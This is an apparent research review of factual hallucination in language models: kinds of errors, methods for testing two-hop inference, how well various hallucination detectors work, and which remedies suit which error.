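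One experiment shows how hard the four kinds of error are to separate. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on written solutions to mathematics problems, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but rose from 43.2% to 67.0% for wrong knowledge and from 12.0% to 29.6% for missing knowledge. Instruction errors also rose, from 35.3% to 61.9%, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge may come from answers in the wrong format.

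### Do PRISM's reasoning items test inference from stored facts?

Wu and colleagues put the premises in the prompt so that gaps in a model's memory would not affect the result. This is a sensible way to test deduction from given facts, but it removes the step at which models fail many two-hop questions, which is recalling a second fact partway through the chain.

The reasoning score also covers very different tasks. It is the unweighted average of ten task scores. Just over half of the points GPT-5.2 loses are on two of these tasks, competition mathematics and code. Three others involve summarising, simplifying or extracting information from a text.

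The closest match to a two-hop question is a task with chains of triples, which has only 117 items. Nineteen of the 24 models scored at least 94% on it, so it hardly distinguishes between good models. Some items may not need a chain. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the prompt contains the fact that the country of Birbhum district is India, followed by the question of which country Birbhum district is in.

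To test inference from memory, a tester could also ask these questions without the triples, after checking that the model knows each one.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the tester wants to know and whether the model's developer allows fine-tuning.

| Aim | Method | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| See whether a commercial model combines real facts | two-hop questions filtered for shared documents, plus the single-fact questions | private data may state the answer |
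| Find the source of a particular error | search the data of an open model | the search misses paraphrases, and other models may differ |
| Cover many rules and subjects | derive questions from a public graph | the graph has errors, and the web may state the conclusions |
| See whether a model can apply a rule | invented facts in the prompt | the model may still fail when it has to recall the facts |
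| Test inference from memory when nobody has stated the conclusion | fine-tune on invented facts that connect to real ones | fine-tuning may change the model's abilities |
| Measure guessing | invented names and private details | a cautious model may also decline questions it could answer |

A good test for a commercial model that outsiders can't fine-tune combines the first and fourth methods. The tester asks filtered questions about real facts, then questions of the same form about invented facts supplied in the prompt. If the model can recall each real fact but fails only on the questions about real facts, the problem is in using facts from memory. If it fails on both sets, it may not be able to apply the rule at all.

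Test questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them. For this reason, Yang and colleagues replaced the names in their paper's table of example questions with a placeholder, but they released the full data set online. A tester should therefore create new questions for each generation of models and keep the answers private.

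## Which detectors and remedies work on which error

A hallucination detector scores a model's answers by how likely they are to be false, so that a system can check or withhold the suspicious ones. Researchers have tested most detectors on questions about single facts. A detector that works well on those questions may miss a false association or a composition error, and a remedy that works on them may fail to fix these errors.

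### Detecting failures of recall

Hron and colleagues built detectors for the models they had trained only on triples. Each model completed the object five times for every subject and relation in its training data, and the detectors learned to tell right completions from wrong ones. In one version of the task, the detector read the whole triple and judged the object. In the other, it received the model's internal representation of one token at a time and had to identify the first wrong token. For both versions, the researchers either trained a new output layer on top of the frozen model or fine-tuned all its parameters.

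Fully fine-tuning a detector worked better than training only a new output layer. By plain accuracy, checking single tokens usually seemed to work better than checking whole triples, and detectors seemed to improve as the model they checked got larger. But larger models made fewer errors, which alone can raise a detector's accuracy. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

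The researchers therefore also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Recall here is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, not a model's recall of facts. Flagging fewer answers usually raises precision but misses more errors, and the area summarises this trade-off across all detector thresholds. By this measure, detection worked better on whole triples than on single tokens, and the errors of the largest, longest-trained models were the hardest to detect.

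The paper states that this area does not depend on how common errors are, but it does. Suppose a detector always flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones:

| | Half of the answers are wrong | 5% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.3% |
| Precision | 94.1% | 45.7% |

The detector separates right from wrong equally well in both columns. Its accuracy rises and its precision falls only because errors have become rarer. Rarity alone may therefore explain part of the decline that Hron and colleagues found. The decline still matters to users, because when a detector has 46% precision, more than half of its alarms are false.

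Most of the studies below use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on how common errors are. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Guesses and false associations

Many detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, a common version, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If a model guesses evenly among 20 cities when asked where Ada's employer is based, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0. If it always wrongly answers "Malmö" because Ada was born there, the entropy is 0, the same as if it always answered correctly.

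Detectors that read a model's internal activations have a similar weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested them on questions made from Wikidata triples. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as a false association, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Otherwise they counted it as an error with no learned association, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston. The table gives the AUROC of five signals for Llama 3 8B.

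| Signal | Errors with no learned association | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's page views on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The attention row is partly circular, because the researchers used attention to sort the errors, but the other signals show a similar gap. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes that these signals mainly reflect whether the model is retrieving something it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Only 16% of Llama's errors were false associations, but mixing them into the detectors' training data lowered the AUROC for the other errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

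Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the experiment that tied surnames to attributes. Detectors did worse as the tie grew stronger, whether they used output probabilities, attention or activation classifiers. To test this on real facts, the researchers compared the Wikipedia articles that mention the things in a question with those that mention the things in the model's answer, and took a large overlap as a sign of a strong association. For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector got steadily worse as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also repeated the same answer more often when the overlap was large, but this is weaker evidence because it covers right answers as well as wrong ones.

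### Errors by models that know the facts

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model knows the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion. In one example, the model must decide whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and did not play with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, but Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with him.

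Their detector removes each key phrase in turn to find the one that most affects the model's choice. It then deletes that phrase and tests the remaining ones in the same way. If a misleading phrase caused a wrong answer, deleting it should let the other clues push the model towards the right one. If the answer was right, deleting the decisive clue should leave the model undecided. A classifier learns to recognise these two patterns.

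The table compares this method with others on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The left column covers choices between two scientists where a separate check showed that the model had learned the relevant facts. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | Choices with known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing key phrases | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
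| Best method using internal states | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement between samples) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Comparison with evidence | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless when the model knew the facts. Comparison with evidence worked best in that case, but only because the researchers supplied full profiles of the scientists. Removing phrases worked less well on mathematics, where an error can arise over many steps rather than from one misleading phrase.

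The high scores for removing phrases depend partly on the test format, because the detector measures how the model's preference shifts between its answer and one alternative. The questions about scientists supply that alternative, but for GSM8K a language model had to generate one, and in ordinary use somebody would have to do the same.

Tong and colleagues suggest matching the detector to the type of error, with disagreement between samples as the best signal for unstable reasoning. Their results fit this only loosely. They classed 26% of the errors in the left-hand column as unstable, yet semantic entropy barely beat chance there. On GSM8K, two methods that rely on disagreement scored 0.79 and 0.50, so the choice of method matters as well as the type of error.

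For ordinary two-hop questions, whether comparing repeated answers reveals an error probably depends on how the model fails. The answers should disagree if the model guesses a city, but they will agree if it returns the bridge entity every time. In that case, a simple check that the answer is a city would catch "Birk".

### Do detectors carry over to other errors?

For *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained activation classifiers on ten data sets, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The signal was strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a Mistral model on TriviaQA, reading the activations there instead of at the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. But a classifier trained on one task carried over only to tasks that needed similar skills. On other tasks,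 it was no better than the model's output probabilities.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and sorted errors by the pattern of answers. A model might give the same wrong answer to one question every time, but many different answers to another. Classifiers could predict these patterns from the model's activations. Predicting the pattern could help in choosing a remedy, but it does not identify the cause. A model may repeat a wrong answer because of a false association, because it stops at the bridge entity or because its training data contained a falsehood.

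Later work found that detectors can transfer poorly even between similar tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors tuned on one data set fell to chance on another, although the reverse transfer worked much better. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), non-linear classifiers trained on model activations from TriviaQA scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on.

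Detectors that use only the text have the same difficulty. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) used a separate model to embed each question and answer, then looked for a typical direction from questions to correct answers. When a language model had written the false answers on request, this method's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.99 within a subject area but 0.50 (chance) across areas. The directions for different areas were almost perpendicular.

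In contrast, a single direction scored 0.96 across finance, medicine and law on falsehoods that a person had written, such as a claim that FDIC stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". On common misconceptions, where true and false answers use similar words, the score was 0.48. Marín argues that embeddings record which words occur together, not which statements are true. By that reasoning, such a detector should barely respond if a model wrote "Malmö" instead of "Lund".

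A later version of the paper suggests why some published scores are so high. It used a larger collection of human-written falsehoods and a simpler test, which labelled as false whichever answer in a pair was less similar to the question. This worked for 88% to 97% of pairs from a benchmark with machine-written falsehoods, but for only 69% to 78% of pairs with human-written ones. The high scores may therefore partly reflect how models write when asked to make things up. Detectors should be tested on errors that a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

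The signal can still be present when a detector fails to carry over to a new subject. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) found in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* that different statistics of a model's internal state respond to different kinds of hallucination, and that many shift when the subject changes. Correcting for this shift raised the AUROC by 34 percentage points in tests that mixed subjects.

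Some evidence suggests that detectors can also transfer in the opposite direction, from reasoning to facts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector trained on multiple-choice reasoning questions. On three sets of factual texts, it picked the true version over versions with one altered fact 52% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Choosing the version with the highest probability under the language model did better, at 58% to 75%. On a fourth set, which required checking claims against evidence, the detector scored 67% and the probability method 65%. The researchers supplied the answers in these tests, so the results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

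None of these experiments isolates the case most relevant here, a detector trained on recall errors and applied to composition errors. Orgad and colleagues used both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions, but they labelled each answer only as right or wrong. A wrong HotpotQA answer may therefore mean that the model lacked one of the facts.

A knowledge graph would allow a cleaner test. A tester could train a detector on a model's answers to one-hop questions, then apply it to two-hop questions for which the model can state both facts correctly. A detector that mainly responds to whether the subject is familiar to the model would probably do badly, because Ada is familiar to the model and it can name her employer.

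### Written reasoning and its costs

Written reasoning is the most direct remedy for composition errors because it supplies the missing bridge entity. Unlike looped architectures or composed training text, it needs no change to a model that can already reason in writing.

But each written step can also introduce a false statement that later steps build on. If the model wrongly writes that Ada works for Corvo, it may recall Corvo's city correctly and still give the wrong answer. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described a related problem they called snowballing, in which a model that commits early to a wrong answer may produce further false claims to support it, including some it would identify as false if asked about them separately. This is unsurprising because next-token prediction continues from whatever text is already there, including the model's own mistakes.

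*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) measured how often a model that misstates a fact while reasoning can state it correctly when asked separately. When a model's final answer was wrong, a second model located the faulty step in the written reasoning. If that step stated a false fact, the researchers turned the fact into a separate question. The model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, so the error was not simply due to missing knowledge. The figure covers only reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so it is not the overall rate at which models misstate known facts. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

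The paper's remedy is a form of reinforcement learning that gives more credit to steps with higher consistency scores. This should discourage unstable mistakes, but it may do little about false associations, and could even reinforce them, because they can be as consistent as the truth.

### Does training for reasoning make models less factual?

A model that reasons at length makes more statements, so it can produce more falsehoods even if a smaller share of its statements is false. For example, a reply with 20 statements and a 5% error rate contains one error on average, compared with half an error for a reply with five statements and a 10% error rate. Comparisons between models also need to account for how often each one abstains.

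The evidence does not support a general claim that training models to reason makes them less factual. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports. They reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that a method improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability. A reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in other ways, such as training data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

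That does not prove that the training is harmless. In the PRISM experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics increased factual errors, although answers in the wrong format may explain part of the increase. Letting an existing model reason before it answers has had more encouraging results than training it to reason. In the reversal test of Calderon and colleagues, it helped GPT-5 recall facts in both directions.

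### Remedies for each error

Supplying missing facts may remove only a minority of a model's errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions about scientists like those above, and separately tests whether the model knows the two facts that matter most for each choice. In one configuration, a Claude model knew both facts for 76.3% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. These mistakes made up 60.7% of all its errors, which implies an overall error rate of about 23.9%. If the model learned every missing fact and then failed on those questions as often as on the others, its overall error rate would fall to 19.0%, a reduction of about a fifth.

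Retrieval systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. This supplies missing facts and also makes models much better at combining facts, even ones they have already memorised. But the system has to find the right documents. The question about the city of Ada's employer doesn't mention Birk, so a search for Ada's name may find only the document that names Birk as her employer. The system then needs a second search, for Birk, and in practice this means writing down the bridge entity.

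Added training data can change the strength of an association. Tong and colleagues continued training three models on facts about pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training data repeated one of these facts more often for one person than for the other. The more uneven the repetition, the more a mention of that fact pushed the model towards the person it had appeared with more often. More balanced text should therefore weaken a false association, although they did not test this as a remedy.

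Training a model to abstain works only if the model can distinguish the questions it should decline from the others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had produced errors with no learned association, and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had produced the same kind of error, but only 28% of those that had produced false associations. That was close to the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on false associations instead raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

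The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Measured" means at least one experiment has tested the remedy on that kind of error, often with small or old models. "Inferred" means the effect is deduced from how the error arises, and "unknown" means the known mechanisms allow no clear prediction. The retrieval measurements come from tests in which researchers put the text in the prompt themselves, so they don't cover search failures.

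| Error | Retrieval | Added training data | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall error | Inferred: helps if the search finds the fact | Measured: repetition helps, but new facts can damage old ones | Measured: works for most errors with no learned association, but loses some right answers |
| Composition error | Measured: very effective for two hops, less so for long chains | Measured: composed text helps with the people it covers, but not with others | Unknown: the model knows both facts, so it may have no sign that anything is missing |
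| Reversal error | Measured: very effective | Measured: reversed text and written-out inferences help | Unknown: the model may recognise the name but be unable to reach the fact from it |
| False association | Measured: mixed, because models sometimes keep the memorised answer | Inferred: more balanced text should weaken the association | Measured: mostly fails |
| Undetermined fact | Inferred: helps only if some document gives the answer | Inferred: helps only if somebody knows the answer | Measured: works, but less well when a name suggests an answer |

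The researchers who trained Llama to refuse could not check whether its training data stated the facts in question. Their 82% may therefore include guesses about undetermined facts as well as recall errors. The difference hardly matters to a user, but it matters to a developer, because repeating facts more often in training could fix only the recall errors.
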